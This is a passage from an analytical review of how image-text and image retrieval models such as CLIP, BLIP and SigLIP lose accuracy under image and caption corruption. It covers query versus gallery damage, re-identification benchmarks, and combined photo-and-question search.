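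Neither search direction consistently loses more accuracy. On Flickr30K, BLIP's relative loss is 15% from image to text (97.3% to 83.0%) and 16% from text to image (87.2% to 73.0%), whereas on COCO the image-to-text loss is larger. Image-to-text search normally has the higher R@1, but for BLIP and fine-tuned TCL this advantage disappears under zoom blur on COCO. Zoom blur also pushes BLIP below zero-shot CLIP in image-to-text search, although BLIP's R@1 on nearly clean images is 24 points higher.

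All these values are averages over the five severities, so they cannot show whether performance declines steadily or collapses at the end. Li, Hu and colleagues provide some indication, because they tested BLIP on COCO photographs corrupted only at the strongest level. Under zoom blur, its image-to-text R@1 was 8.4% before any adaptation. If the two setups are comparable, R@1 at the four milder levels would have to average about 36% to produce the 30.7% in the table. The 30.7% would then be too low for slight zoom blur and too high for severe zoom blur.

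### Which model is most robust, and why

Qiu and colleagues give two different answers about which model is most robust. When they discuss image damage, they call zero-shot CLIP more robust than the other models and suggest its 400 million training pairs as a possible reason. They then write that BLIP is the most robust on both datasets, for both image and text damage, and attribute this to its training objective, which includes generating captions.

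Their numbers support the claim about BLIP for text damage, such as typos, swapped words and paraphrases, where BLIP has the smallest drop on both sets (3.9% on Flickr30K and 6.6% on COCO). For image damage, BLIP ranks fourth of seven on Flickr30K. On COCO, it ties for first with zero-shot CLIP in the published figures and ranks second in the corrected ones.

BLIP's rank on Flickr30K depends heavily on snow and frost. Under snow, BLIP has a lower RSUM than ALBEF on Flickr30K (456.6 against 532.0) but a higher one on COCO (432.8 against 408.8). There is no obvious reason for this reversal, and one of the runs may contain an error. Without snow and frost, the drops on Flickr30K would be 6.1% for zero-shot CLIP, 7.9% for fine-tuned CLIP, 8.3% for BLIP and 9.1% for ALBEF. This would move BLIP ahead of ALBEF and leave zero-shot CLIP first.

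#### Fine-tuning

Comparing zero-shot CLIP with fine-tuned BLIP does not separate the effect of the model from the effect of fine-tuning. Among the fine-tuned versions, CLIP has the smallest drop on Flickr30K, followed by ALBEF, BLIP, TCL and ViLT. The ranking changes on COCO, where BLIP has the smallest drop, followed by ALBEF, TCL, CLIP and ViLT.

CLIP and TCL were each tested zero-shot and fine-tuned, so their results show the effect of fine-tuning within a single model. The table gives the change in RSUM from the zero-shot to the fine-tuned version.

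| Model and test set | Clean | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30K | +10.6 | +0.1 |
| CLIP, COCO | +26.0 | +8.2 |
| TCL, Flickr30K | +9.6 | +88.8 |
| TCL, COCO | +20.0 | +59.1 |

Fine-tuning improved CLIP on clean photographs, but most or all of that gain disappeared on damaged ones. For TCL, the gain on damaged photographs was several times the gain on clean ones. Fine-tuning therefore does not consistently make retrieval more robust or more fragile. Plausibly, CLIP had already learned to handle some damage from its huge collection of web images, and fine-tuning then specialised it for clean photographs, while TCL had seen far fewer images and had more to gain. But fine-tuning often changes image resolution and augmentation too, and either could affect how well a model handles blur and pixelation. The study tested only two models, too few to separate these causes.

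#### Training data

The main evidence that training data explains robustness is zero-shot CLIP, which trained on more image-text pairs than any of the other models and has the smallest drop on damaged images. Qiu and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues, which identified a diverse training distribution as the main cause of CLIP's robustness. However, CLIP differs from BLIP in much more than its data. It has no captioning objective and no matching head to re-score a shortlist, and it uses a different image encoder.

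The text results also count against the simple argument that more training data makes a model robust in general. Despite its large training set, zero-shot CLIP loses 13.4% on COCO when captions are damaged, the most of all seven versions, and 7.8% on Flickr30K, twice as much as BLIP. The size of the training set may well help the image encoder, but it doesn't explain why the text side is so sensitive to typos.

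#### The training objective

The evidence that BLIP's captioning objective makes it more robust is weaker. CLIP has no such objective, yet its performance drops less than BLIP's when Flickr30K images are damaged. BLIP's performance drops less than ALBEF's on COCO, but the two models also differ in training data. BLIP's consistent lead on damaged text fits the hypothesis, since learning to write captions might make a model better at reading them, but it fits other explanations equally well.

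Qiu and colleagues also recommend additional losses like TCL's, because TCL was far more robust than ALBEF in visual reasoning, a task in which a model decides whether a statement about two photographs is true. In retrieval, however, fine-tuned TCL has a slightly larger drop than ALBEF on both sets.

The visual reasoning result looks unreliable. ALBEF's accuracy fell from 83.1% on clean photographs to between 51% and 54% under every corruption, including brightness, which lowers the other models' accuracy by about six points at most. It also fell to about 53% when the images were intact and only the style of the sentence had changed. Guessing would give about 50%, so a uniform drop to near that level looks more like a fault in the evaluation than sensitivity to blur or noise. In visual entailment, a similar task, the published drop is 8.3% for ALBEF and 4.3% for TCL, but ALBEF's own accuracies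 (80.9% clean and 77.2% damaged) give a drop of 4.5%. With that correction, TCL's advantage almost disappears there too.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train the same architecture several times and change only the data or only the objective. The comparison between ALBEF and TCL comes closest to this, and in that comparison TCL's extra loss did not improve retrieval with damaged images.

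### Model size and patch size

There is more controlled evidence on the size of the image encoder, but it comes from classification. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) used their new test framework, DeepBench, to compare several versions of CLIP that OpenAI had trained on the same data. The task amounts to image-to-text retrieval from a tiny gallery, with 4 labels in the driving test and 101 in the food test. The labels are also much easier to tell apart than 25,000 captions, many of which describe similar scenes, and the tests don't include text-to-image retrieval. The results may therefore not carry over to caption retrieval.

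DeepBench tests models on image corruptions chosen to suit each setting. Koddenbrock and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o a description of each setting and a list of image operations, and asked it ten times which ones were relevant. They kept the operations it chose in a majority of its answers, such as clouds for satellite images. They then calculated each model's mean corruption error by dividing its error rate under each corruption by that of a reference model, the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, and averaging the results. A value below 1 is better than the reference.

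The names describe the encoders. ViT is short for vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches. "B" means base size, "L" means large, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. The input image is 224 pixels wide in every column but the last.

| Setting | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0.84 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
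| Food photographs | 1.51 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Manufacturing | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Medical images | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Faces | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Satellite images | 1.40 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The large encoder made fewer errors on damaged images than ViT-B/32 in every setting except driving, and fewer than ViT-B/16 in every setting except manufacturing. Its errors also rose less from clean to damaged images than theirs did in all six settings, so its advantage goes beyond a better score on clean images. The large encoder also uses slightly smaller patches, so the models differ in more than size.

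Patch size alone had no consistent effect on total errors. ViT-B/16 divides an image into 196 patches and ViT-B/32 into 49, and each had the lower corruption error in three settings. However, errors rose less from clean to damaged images with ViT-B/16 in five settings. In driving, for example, ViT-B/32 was more accurate on clean images (82% against 74%) but lost more accuracy when the images were damaged. Smaller patches may therefore limit the loss without guaranteeing a better final result.

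The detailed results show that higher resolution lowered the corruption error in all six settings, although one summary in the paper states the opposite. Part of this gain comes from better accuracy on clean images, which improved in five settings. The rise in errors from clean to corrupted images was smaller at 336 pixels in three settings and larger in the other three, so higher resolution made the model better overall but not reliably less sensitive to corruption.

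The reference model's scores may be too low, which would affect these comparisons. Koddenbrock and colleagues also ran ViT-L/14 with QuickGELU, a different activation function (the simple nonlinear step inside each layer). This version had lower corruption error than the reference in five settings, and its clean accuracy on medical images was 97%, compared with 85% for the reference. The researchers conclude that QuickGELU improves robustness. But a network also loses accuracy when it is run with a different activation function from the one it was trained with. If that happened to the reference model, its scores understate what the large encoder can do, and the gap between large and base models could be wider or narrower than the table shows, depending on whether the base models had the same problem.

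DeepBench also offers a way to test a system without labelled data, by counting how often damage to an image changes the predicted label. This flip rate had a strong negative correlation with accuracy, between −0.75 and −1.00. The operator of a photo search could likewise damage a sample of queries and count how often the first result changes, though some changes would be harmless and a few would correct an earlier mistake.

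In all six settings of a separate comparison, CLIP had a lower corruption error than SigLIP and ALIGN, another dual encoder trained on web data. The CLIP model was the large ViT-L/14, while SigLIP had a base-size encoder with 16-pixel patches. Size alone could account for CLIP's lead over SigLIP, so the result is not good evidence that CLIP's loss function or training data makes it more robust.

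## Damage to the query and damage to the gallery

A damaged photograph can be the query, as when a customer searches an online shop with a blurred phone picture, or a stored image, as when a seller has uploaded a blurred picture. Damage to the query changes the scores of all the stored images for that search, whereas damage to a stored image changes only that image's score, but does so each time anyone searches.

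### What changes in the scores

Let q be the embedding of the query and gⱼ the embedding of stored item j, so the item's score is q·gⱼ. Damage that moves q by d adds d·gⱼ to this score. Every item's score changes, generally by a different amount, because d·gⱼ depends on the item. In *SPARC*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in CLIP by masking increasing amounts of the surroundings in query photographs. Similarity to the correct match fell more than similarity to the strongest wrong one, so the margin between the two shrank.

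If damage instead moves one stored item k by e, only that item's score changes:

q·(gₖ + e) = q·gₖ + q·e

The item drops in the ranking if q·e is negative and rises if it is positive. A damaged stored image can therefore be missing from relevant searches and appear in irrelevant ones.

If damage shifts every stored image's embedding by the same vector c, each score becomes q·gⱼ + q·c. The ranking stays the same because q·c is the same for every item. Shifting every query by the same vector, however, can change the ranking, as the earlier example of noisy photographs showed.

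The caption "A dog sleeps on a sofa" from the opening example shows the difference. Suppose that q·c is −0.06 for this caption.

| Damaged photographs | Beach photo | Sofa photo (correct) | Bus photo | First result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.12 | Sofa |
| All three | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | Sofa |
| Only the sofa photo | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.12 | Beach |
| Only the beach photo | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.12 | Sofa |

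With this caption, the search fails only when the correct photo is damaged and the beach photo is clean. With a different caption, for which q·c is +0.06 and the clean scores are the same, damaging only the beach photo would raise its score to 0.30, above that of the correct photo.

The protection is exact only before the vectors are scaled back to length one. Cosine similarity divides each score by the length of gⱼ + c, which is greater when gⱼ has a larger dot product with c. Suppose c has length 0.5 and its dot product is 0.1 with the sofa photo and −0.1 with the beach photo. The new lengths are 1.20 and 1.02, so the sofa photo's score falls from 0.22 to 0.183 and the beach photo's from 0.18 to 0.176. The sofa photo still ranks higher, but its lead shrinks from 0.04 to 0.007. Real damage also shifts each image's vector partly in its own direction, and only the shift shared by all the images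 cancels when their scores are compared.

### Partly shifted galleries

The clearest measurement of a partly shifted gallery comes from a test without damage. In *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to search collections of text documents with text queries. They replaced a random share of the documents with screenshots of the same text, so the content did not change. They scored the searches with NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. The score was 0.22 with no screenshots, 0.02 when 99% of the documents were screenshots, and 0.36 when all of them were.

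CLIP gives a text query a higher similarity to other texts than to images, almost regardless of content. When 99% of the documents were screenshots, the few remaining texts filled the top places whether or not they were relevant. When every document was a screenshot, this bias applied to all of them equally and no longer affected the ranking. The researchers also simulated a search in which every screenshot scored zero, and the resulting curve closely matched CLIP's.

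*Chaos in the Text* (2026) reports a similar bias in all three models it examined: irrelevant texts frequently outscored relevant images.

A blurred photograph differs much less from a sharp one than a screenshot does from a text, so any retrieval disadvantage for blurred images should be far smaller. But it would affect average recall in the same way. As the share of damaged images in a gallery grows, more searches have a damaged target, and average recall can keep falling until few clean images are left to compete with the damaged ones.

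Li, Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average text embedding from each text's embedding and the average image embedding from each image's embedding, which flattened the curve. To correct for damage in the same way, the operator of a photo collection would first have to know which images are damaged.

### Searches for people and animals

The most direct comparison of query and gallery damage comes from person re-identification, the task of finding the same pedestrian in pictures from other cameras. In *Benchmarks for Corruption Invariant Person Re-identification*, Chen, Wang and Zheng (2021) damaged the queries, the gallery or both. They used the 19 ImageNet-C corruptions, which include the four extra types, and added rain. Each damaged image got one corruption type at one of five severities, both chosen at random. They averaged the results over ten random draws, or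 three for the largest dataset.

Most people appear in several gallery images, so the benchmark has three scores. Rank-1 is the share of queries whose first result shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) accounts for the positions of all the correct images. The third score, mINP, depends on the hardest match, and for each query it divides the number of correct images by the rank of the last one. If a person has 20 correct images and the last is at rank 25, the value is 0.8, but if the last is at rank 5,000, it is 0.004.

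These are the results in percent for a ResNet-50 network on Market-1501, which has 3,368 queries and 19,732 gallery images:

| Damaged side | Rank-1 | mAP | mINP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Query | 30.5 | 26.4 | 14.3 |
| Gallery | 77.2 | 27.0 | 0.4 |
| Both | 27.3 | 8.5 | 0.2 |

Damage to the query and damage to the gallery look equally harmful by mAP, but one of the other two scores is worse when the query is damaged and the other is worse when the gallery is. A damaged query is compared with every image of the person, so a bad embedding can spoil all the matches at once. In a damaged gallery, some of the person's images have only light damage and stay near the top of the ranking, while the worst ones fall towards the bottom.

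If this explanation is right, damage to the gallery should lower Rank-1 more when each person has fewer gallery images. Two other datasets in the benchmark fit this prediction. MSMT17 has about 27 gallery images per person and CUHK03 about 8. With a method called AGW, gallery damage lowered Rank-1 by 18% on MSMT17 (75.2 to 61.5) and by 48% on CUHK03 (64.6 to 33.4). The datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

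#### When the query and the gallery share the damage

A photograph used as a query can have the same kind of damage as some of the stored images. If the same vector c moves both, the score is

(q + c)·(gⱼ + c) = q·gⱼ + c·gⱼ + q·c + ‖c‖²

Stored images without the damage get only the first two terms. If c has length 0.5, the last term adds 0.25 to the score, far more than a typical margin. A noisy query could then rank noisy pictures of the wrong person above clean pictures of the right one. If the whole gallery has the same damage, every image gets the same increase, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

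Chen, Wang and Zheng also tested their own robust model, CIL, with the same type of damage on every query and gallery image. Its mAP averaged 45.7% over the 20 types, compared with 28.0% when every image had a random type. Fixing the severity but leaving the types random hardly helped, giving an average of 30.8%. This suggests that mixing types of damage causes much of the harm, as the formula would predict. These results don't separate the benefit of a uniform gallery from the benefit of a query that matches it.

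#### Tigers, cattle, dogs and sea stars

In *DARA*, Xie and Xu (2026) repeated the comparison for individual animals. In their main tests they damaged only the queries, on the grounds that a new field photograph is often poor while the reference pictures are good. A supplementary table adds the other two settings. They used eight ImageNet-C corruptions, again with a random type and severity for each image. The table below gives Rank-1 in percent for MobileNetV2, a small image network, after ordinary fine-tuning on undamaged pictures.

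| Animals | Clean | Damaged query | Damaged gallery | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigers | 92.2 | 24.2 | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Cattle | 98.8 | 53.9 | 78.8 | 52.1 |
| Dogs | 84.6 | 29.8 | 53.2 | 26.9 |
| Sea stars | 69.3 | 19.4 | 36.8 | 23.0 |

The pattern for animals is the same as for people. Damage to the query lowers Rank-1 more, damage to the gallery lowers mINP more, and the two mAP values are within four points of each other for every species. For tigers and sea stars, Rank-1 was higher when both the query and the gallery were damaged than when only the query was, though mAP was lower. A noisy query may match a noisy picture of the same animal better than it matches a clean one.

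The difference between damaging the query and damaging the gallery also depends on the encoder. After Xie and Xu fine-tuned the whole network on damaged pictures, Rank-1 with damaged queries was within three points of Rank-1 with a damaged gallery for all four species. Before that, the gap was 17 to 32 points.

#### How far these results carry over

Both studies used image-to-image models, so their measurements carry over only partly to image-text retrieval. The formulas above still apply, because they hold for any search by dot product.

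The main obstacle to applying the re-identification results to text-to-image search is the number of correct images. In COCO and Flickr30K, each caption has only one correct photograph. If that photograph is badly damaged, no lightly damaged second picture can take its place, so we should not expect the high Rank-1 seen under gallery damage. (With one correct item, mINP equals the mean reciprocal rank.) A shop that stores six photographs of each product is closer to the re-identification case. A text query also cannot share the blur of a stored photograph, so the ‖c‖² bonus does not arise.

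### Products, categories and videos

*NoiseStat* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2025) tested five dual encoders on 10,000 clothing photographs and their descriptions from the Fashion200k dataset. In one test, a clean description had to find its photograph in a gallery where every image had the same type of damage. In the other, a damaged photograph had to find its clean original. This second test is image-to-image retrieval and uses only the image encoder. The table gives R@1 in percent for two of the models, SigLIP-2 and CLIP.

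| Damage | Text to damaged gallery: SigLIP-2 | CLIP | Damaged photo to clean gallery: SigLIP-2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 8.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Fog | 29.3 | 6.3 | 99.8 | 91.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 27.9 | 6.0 | 84.0 | 28.9 |
| Motion blur | 21.2 | 4.7 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| Greyscale | 18.7 | 3.6 | 98.4 | 67.7 |
| Fog, noise, blur and warping | 16.8 | 3.3 | 27.0 | 3.6 |
| Specks, motion blur and a black box | 10.6 | 1.1 | 10.3 | 0.6 |

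Removing colour shows that the two tests measure different things. With SigLIP-2, searching with a greyscale photograph nearly always finds the original, because the shape and folds of the garment are still visible. But R@1 for the text search falls by 44%, because descriptions such as "white silk blouse" name the colour, and greyscale removes the evidence for it.

The mixture of fog, noise, blur and warping has the opposite effect, lowering SigLIP-2's R@1 by half in the text search and by 73% in the photo search. This fits the derivation. In the text search, all the stored images have the same kind of damage, so the common part of the shift cancels, while in the photo search only the query shifts. The result doesn't prove the derivation, because the two searches also differ in query type and in how hard they are without damage.

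Maiti and Chowdhury also measured the cosine similarity between each photograph's clean and damaged embeddings. Under that mixture, the average was 0.79 for CLIP and 0.78 for SigLIP-2. SigLIP-2 still found the original more than seven times as often as CLIP, so here too the distance an embedding moves does not determine the ranking.

*Category-level Text-to-Image Retrieval Improved* (Khan, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gallery test, which used category names as queries to find all images of each class in ImageNet-C. CLIP's performance dropped by 6.3% at the lowest severity and by 30.9% at the highest. Each name matches many images, so this result is also a poor guide to searches for one particular photograph.

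Schiappa, Vyas and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations* (2022), damaged the stored videos in two text-to-video test sets, using 90 combinations of damage type and severity. Separately, they changed the text queries in up to 35 ways. On MSRVTT, a set of short clips, a model called VideoCLIP kept on average 66% of its clean R@5 when the videos were damaged and 86% when the queries had realistic changes, such as typos. On cooking videos, it kept 50% and 86%, respectively.

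These results do not show that damage to the gallery is worse than damage to the query. The gallery always contained videos and the queries were always text, so the type of data could explain the difference. The image encoder also made a large difference. Under visual noise on MSRVTT, VideoCLIP kept only 22% of its R@5, while FIT, which uses a vision transformer, kept 81%. All the stored videos had the same type of noise, so VideoCLIP's low figure also shows that a shift common to the whole gallery gives only limited protection.

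The same study damaged the query and the gallery at once. FIT kept all of its R@5 with irrelevant text added to the query and 98% with JPEG compression on the videos, but only 89% with both. Damage that is too small on either side to push the correct item out of the top five can do so when combined.

In the caption benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, zero-shot CLIP lost about twice as large a share of its R@1 on COCO with damaged queries as with a damaged gallery. The gallery loss may have been small because each test applied one type of damage to the whole gallery. The two retrieval directions also differ in their number of correct items, so here too the losses are not strictly comparable.

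### Galleries in realistic proportions

None of these studies damaged a realistic share of a gallery, such as 5% or 20%, and left the rest clean. The tests on people and animals applied random damage to every stored image, while the tests on products and captions applied the same type of damage to every image, the case where a common shift does the least harm. Recent work on robust retrieval often leaves the gallery undamaged. Mao and colleagues search a fixed gallery of complete items, as do Xie and Xu in their main tests.

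An average over all queries could also hide the problem. Suppose 10% of the stored photographs are damaged, and R@1 falls from 80% to 40% for their captions but stays at 80% for the others. Overall R@1 then falls only four points, to 76%, although half of the damaged photographs that used to rank first no longer do.

A suitable test would keep the queries fixed, damage a random share of the gallery, and report recall separately for clean and damaged targets. It would also count how often damaged images appear among the wrong results, since a few of them might rank highly in many unrelated searches. Repeating the test with one type of damage and then with a mixture would show how much the shift shared by damaged images matters. In real collections, damage may come in batches, for example from one bad scanner or old camera, so the damaged images may share a subject as well as a fault, which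 a random selection would not reproduce.

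## Searching with a photograph and a text together

Many visual searches combine a photograph with text. A shopper might upload a picture of a dress and type "the same in red, with longer sleeves", or photograph a flower and ask what it is. Tests show little sign that the text makes up for detail lost when the photograph is blurred, and in many systems adding a short question lowers accuracy even when the photograph is clean.

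### A picture plus a change

The dress search is an example of composed retrieval, in which the query is a reference image plus a text describing a change to it, and the target is an image showing the result. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Text-Image Composed Retrieval*, Sun, Gu and Gong (2023) built two test sets for this task from existing collections of everyday photographs (CIRR-C) and garment pictures (FashionIQ-C). They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to the images and, separately, seven kinds of damage to the texts, such as typos and repeated words.

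The image damage apparently affected the gallery as well as the reference images. Sun and colleagues don't say this explicitly, but a CLIP search that used only the text also got worse, even though its query was intact. Under glass blur, its R@10 was 29% of the clean value.

Relative robustness, γ, is the share of clean recall that a method keeps under corruption, or one minus the relative drop. The table gives R@10 on CIRR-C, with γ averaged over the 15 corruptions at the highest severity.

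| Method | Clean R@10 | Share kept (γ) | Damaged R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIRG | 55.1 | 44% | 24 |
| ARTEMIS | 59.0 | 47% | 28 |
| MAAF | 49.9 | 52% | 26 |
| CIRPLANT | 68.8 | 63% | 43 |
| CLIP4CIR | 80.3 | 65% | 52 |

CLIP4CIR, which merges CLIP's image and text embeddings with a small trained network, was the most robust model. On FashionIQ-C, FashionViL kept slightly more of its recall (52% against 51%), but only because its recall on clean images was lower. FashionViL's R@10 on corrupted images averaged 12.3%, compared with 18.2% for CLIP4CIR.

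Sun and colleagues credit large-scale pretraining for robustness on CIRR-C, since the three weakest methods were not pretrained on image-text pairs. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because CIRPLANT came close to CLIP4CIR in relative robustness after pretraining on 6.5 million pairs, about a sixtieth of CLIP's 400 million.

The results also show little about the effect of damaging only the reference image, because much of the loss may come from the damaged gallery. Text-only search, which doesn't use the reference image, kept 29% of its recall under glass blur, and CLIP4CIR kept 28%. Under low contrast, they kept 19% and 16%.

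CIRR also has a small gallery for each query, made up of five images that closely resemble the reference image. In these small galleries, the methods kept roughly 60% to 90% of their recall, compared with 40% to 80% in the full gallery. Sun and colleagues conclude that a smaller gallery makes retrieval more stable. This is plausible because fewer images can outrank the correct one, but chance also raises the share of recall kept. Picking at random from five images gives an R@1 of 20%. The text-only search had a clean R@1 of 53.7% in the small galleries, so it would keep 37% of that even if damage reduced it to guessing. In a gallery of thousands, it would keep almost nothing by guessing.

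Some later work on composed retrieval uses "robust" in a different sense. *INTENT* (2026), for example, deals with mismatched training examples and irrelevant content in the reference image.

### A photograph plus a question

In the flower search, the text is a question about the object in the picture, not a description of a change to it, and nearly all the evidence has to come from the photograph. SnapBench, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, tests this kind of search.

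The dataset has 1,145 queries, each a photograph with a short question such as "What kind of plant is this?". The language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote the questions under instructions to name the category but never the species, brand or individual. The gallery has 9,085 items, each an image with a caption that names its main subject. Ten annotators judged the candidates for each query. On average, a query has 4.8 correct items and 3.5 "hard negatives", which are wrong items of a similar kind.

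Only the query is corrupted. Fifteen image operations, each at three severities, make 45 image conditions. The eight text conditions are four kinds of typo, a repeated word, a swapped word, an added irrelevant sentence ("Traffic was bad today.") and "What is this?" in place of the whole question.

The 16 models include four dual encoders and twelve MLLM embedders. For the dual encoders, Chen and colleagues averaged two similarities, one between the query photograph and the gallery image and one between the question and the caption:

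joint score = ½ (image-to-image similarity + text-to-text similarity)

Each MLLM embedder encoded the image and text together using its own method. In both cases, the query photograph can match a gallery photograph directly, so the scores are not comparable with those from caption retrieval.

To check that such damage is common, Chen and colleagues examined 5,000 uploads to a Tencent image search service. Automatic checks flagged 58% of the photographs, and in 35% of uploads they flagged both the photograph and the question. The paper also reports that 25% of uploads had something cropped out or lost and 17% had something added. Those two figures are harder to trust because the paper describes only checks for blur, darkness, overexposure and compression, which don't directly reveal a crop or a watermark.

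The paper presents SnapBench as the first paired benchmark for this kind of search. ImageNet-C is also paired, since Khan and colleagues, like its creators, describe it as damaged versions of the same validation images. SnapBench adds a fixed gallery with many close but incorrect matches, and queries in which both the photograph and the question are damaged.

### What damage to the photograph costs

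Across the 16 models, mean R@1 fell from 63.2% on clean queries to 57.9% on queries with damaged photographs. The mean loss grew with severity, from 0.8 points at the mildest level to 3.8 at the middle level and 11.2 at the strongest. The table shows R@1 in percent for selected models, averaged over the four groups of image operations.

| Model | Clean | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
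| CLIP-ViT-L/14 | 49.5 | 48.8 | 44.9 | 36.1 |
| BLIP-ITM-L | 57.3 | 57.4 | 54.4 | 47.1 |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 67.0 | 66.1 | 62.4 | 51.0 |
| GME-2B | 61.8 | 63.1 | 61.1 | 55.7 |
| GME-7B | 68.0 | 67.1 | 64.6 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 64.6 | 64.1 | 61.3 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 65.5 | 64.6 | 62.4 | 55.8 |
| Ops-MM-2B | 77.6 | 76.7 | 74.4 | 66.5 |
| Ops-MM-7B | 79.1 | 78.4 | 75.4 | 67.8 |

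The first three are dual encoders and the rest are MLLM embedders. The number at the end of an embedder's name is its size in billions of parameters.

The type of damage matters as much as the severity. These are the mean losses at the strongest level:

| Group | Operations | Loss in R@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | cropping, downscaling | 16.3 points |
| Degrade | low light, overexposure, defocus, motion blur, compression, low resolution | 12.5 points |
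| Add | watermark, mosaic, scribbles, phone interface elements | 10.9 points |
| Transform | rotation, perspective, lens distortion | 5.2 points |

Chen and colleagues explain the order by noting that cropping can cut out the object the search needs, while a tilted photograph still shows all of it. But the order doesn't hold for the best models. Ops-MM-7B loses 21 points in the "degrade" group and 8 in the "remove" group, and Ops-MM-2B shows the same reversal.

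Ops-MM-7B also does worse under medium geometric damage (70.1%) than under strong (74.8%), possibly because of the rotation settings. The medium level rotates the photograph by 45 degrees. The strong level rotates it by 180, which turns it upside down but keeps its edges horizontal and vertical, so it is not necessarily harder to recognize than at the medium level.

The paper gives two different sets of dual-encoder scores for the groups of image operations, which affects the earlier comparison of SigLIP-SO400M with GME-2B under the strongest cropping and downscaling. The main results give SigLIP-SO400M an R@1 of 41.7%, which puts it behind GME-2B, but a later table gives 56.1%, which would keep it ahead. The averages over all image damage differ by less than a point, so the two tables may group the operations differently.

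#### Sudden failures

Seven operations (mosaic, low light, downscaling, cropping, watermarks, low resolution and defocus) ruin the search only at the strongest level. The other eight lower accuracy more gradually. Part of the difference may come from the spacing of the levels. The defocus setting goes from 1 to 3.5 and then to 10, and low light reduces brightness to 70%, 40% and then 15%. With more levels in between, some of these sudden drops might look gradual.

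To test whether the target was still identifiable under the strongest damage, annotators examined 750 photographs, about 50 per operation. They could identify it in only 10% of cases for mosaic, watermark, low light, downscaling and cropping, but in 95% for compression, motion blur and rotation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the first five operations mostly test a limit that no model could overcome.

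The retrieval scores contradict this. Cropping and downscaling are two of those five operations. If the average across all five is 10%, the average for these two can be at most 25%, even if the other three left no target identifiable. Yet the models still ranked a correct item first in 47% of searches with strong cropping or downscaling, and Ops-MM-7B did so in 71%. The questions cannot explain this, because Ops-MM-7B has an R@1 of only about 24% when it searches with the question alone.

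A likely explanation is that the two tasks need different evidence. A person who sees a tiny or cropped picture has to name the object, while the model only has to rank a correct item above the others. Colours and layout can be enough for that, particularly if the gallery contains a similar photograph of the same thing. Whether people can recognise the object in a damaged photograph is therefore a poor test of whether the photograph still contains enough information for a search.

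Colours and layout can also mislead models. Chen and colleagues inspected about 1,000 failed searches and found cases in which the model had relied mainly on the background. In one, a mosaic covered a car key and the model returned a picture with a similar background pattern.

### Why a vague question can lower accuracy

Damaging the question hardly changed the results of the joint search, because the question contributed little useful information. Mean R@1 was 63.5% with typos, 63.7% with repeated or swapped words and 63.9% with the two sentence-level changes, all slightly above the 63.2% with undamaged questions. Typos did harm retrieval when GME-7B searched with the question alone, lowering its R@1 from 24.9% to 18.1%.

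On clean queries, all 16 models had a lower R@1 when searching with the photograph and text together than when searching with the photograph alone in a gallery of images without captions. The difference averaged 11 points. Chen and colleagues call this loss "coarse-text drag".

The averaging formula shows how it can happen. Suppose someone photographs a tulip and asks, "What flower is this?" The gallery has a tulip picture with the caption "Red tulips in a field" and a rose picture with the caption "A bunch of flowers, mostly roses". The numbers in this example are invented.

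| Item | Image similarity | Text similarity | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulips | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Roses | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

The photograph alone gives the right answer. The question doesn't identify the flower, but it resembles the second caption more because both contain a word for flower. The joint margin is half the sum of the two separate margins, here ½ (0.04 − 0.12) = −0.04, so the second caption scores higher because this incidental similarity in wording outweighs the visual evidence.

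MLLM embedders have no such formula, but several lose just as much. The next table compares the joint search with the photograph-only search. "Damaged" is the average over all image damage.

| Model | Joint, clean | Photo only, clean | Joint, damaged | Photo only, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 | 49.5 | 73.5 | 43.2 | 63.1 |
| BLIP-ITM-L | 57.3 | 73.7 | 53.0 | 66.7 |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 67.0 | 82.6 | 59.8 | 74.3 |
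| GME-2B | 61.8 | 65.4 | 59.9 | 62.8 |
| GME-7B | 68.0 | 76.3 | 63.6 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 64.6 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 65.5 | 83.8 | 60.9 | 77.6 |
| Ops-MM-2B | 77.6 | 79.6 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Ops-MM-7B | 79.1 | 80.5 | 73.9 | 72.1 |

Of these models, only Ops-MM-7B does better with the question when the photograph is damaged, and only by about two points. For CLIP and the Qwen models, dropping the question raises R@1 by far more than all the image damage lowers it. A vaguer question can also help. With the irrelevant extra sentence or "What is this?", the R@1 of Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B rose from 64.6% to an average of 71.0%.

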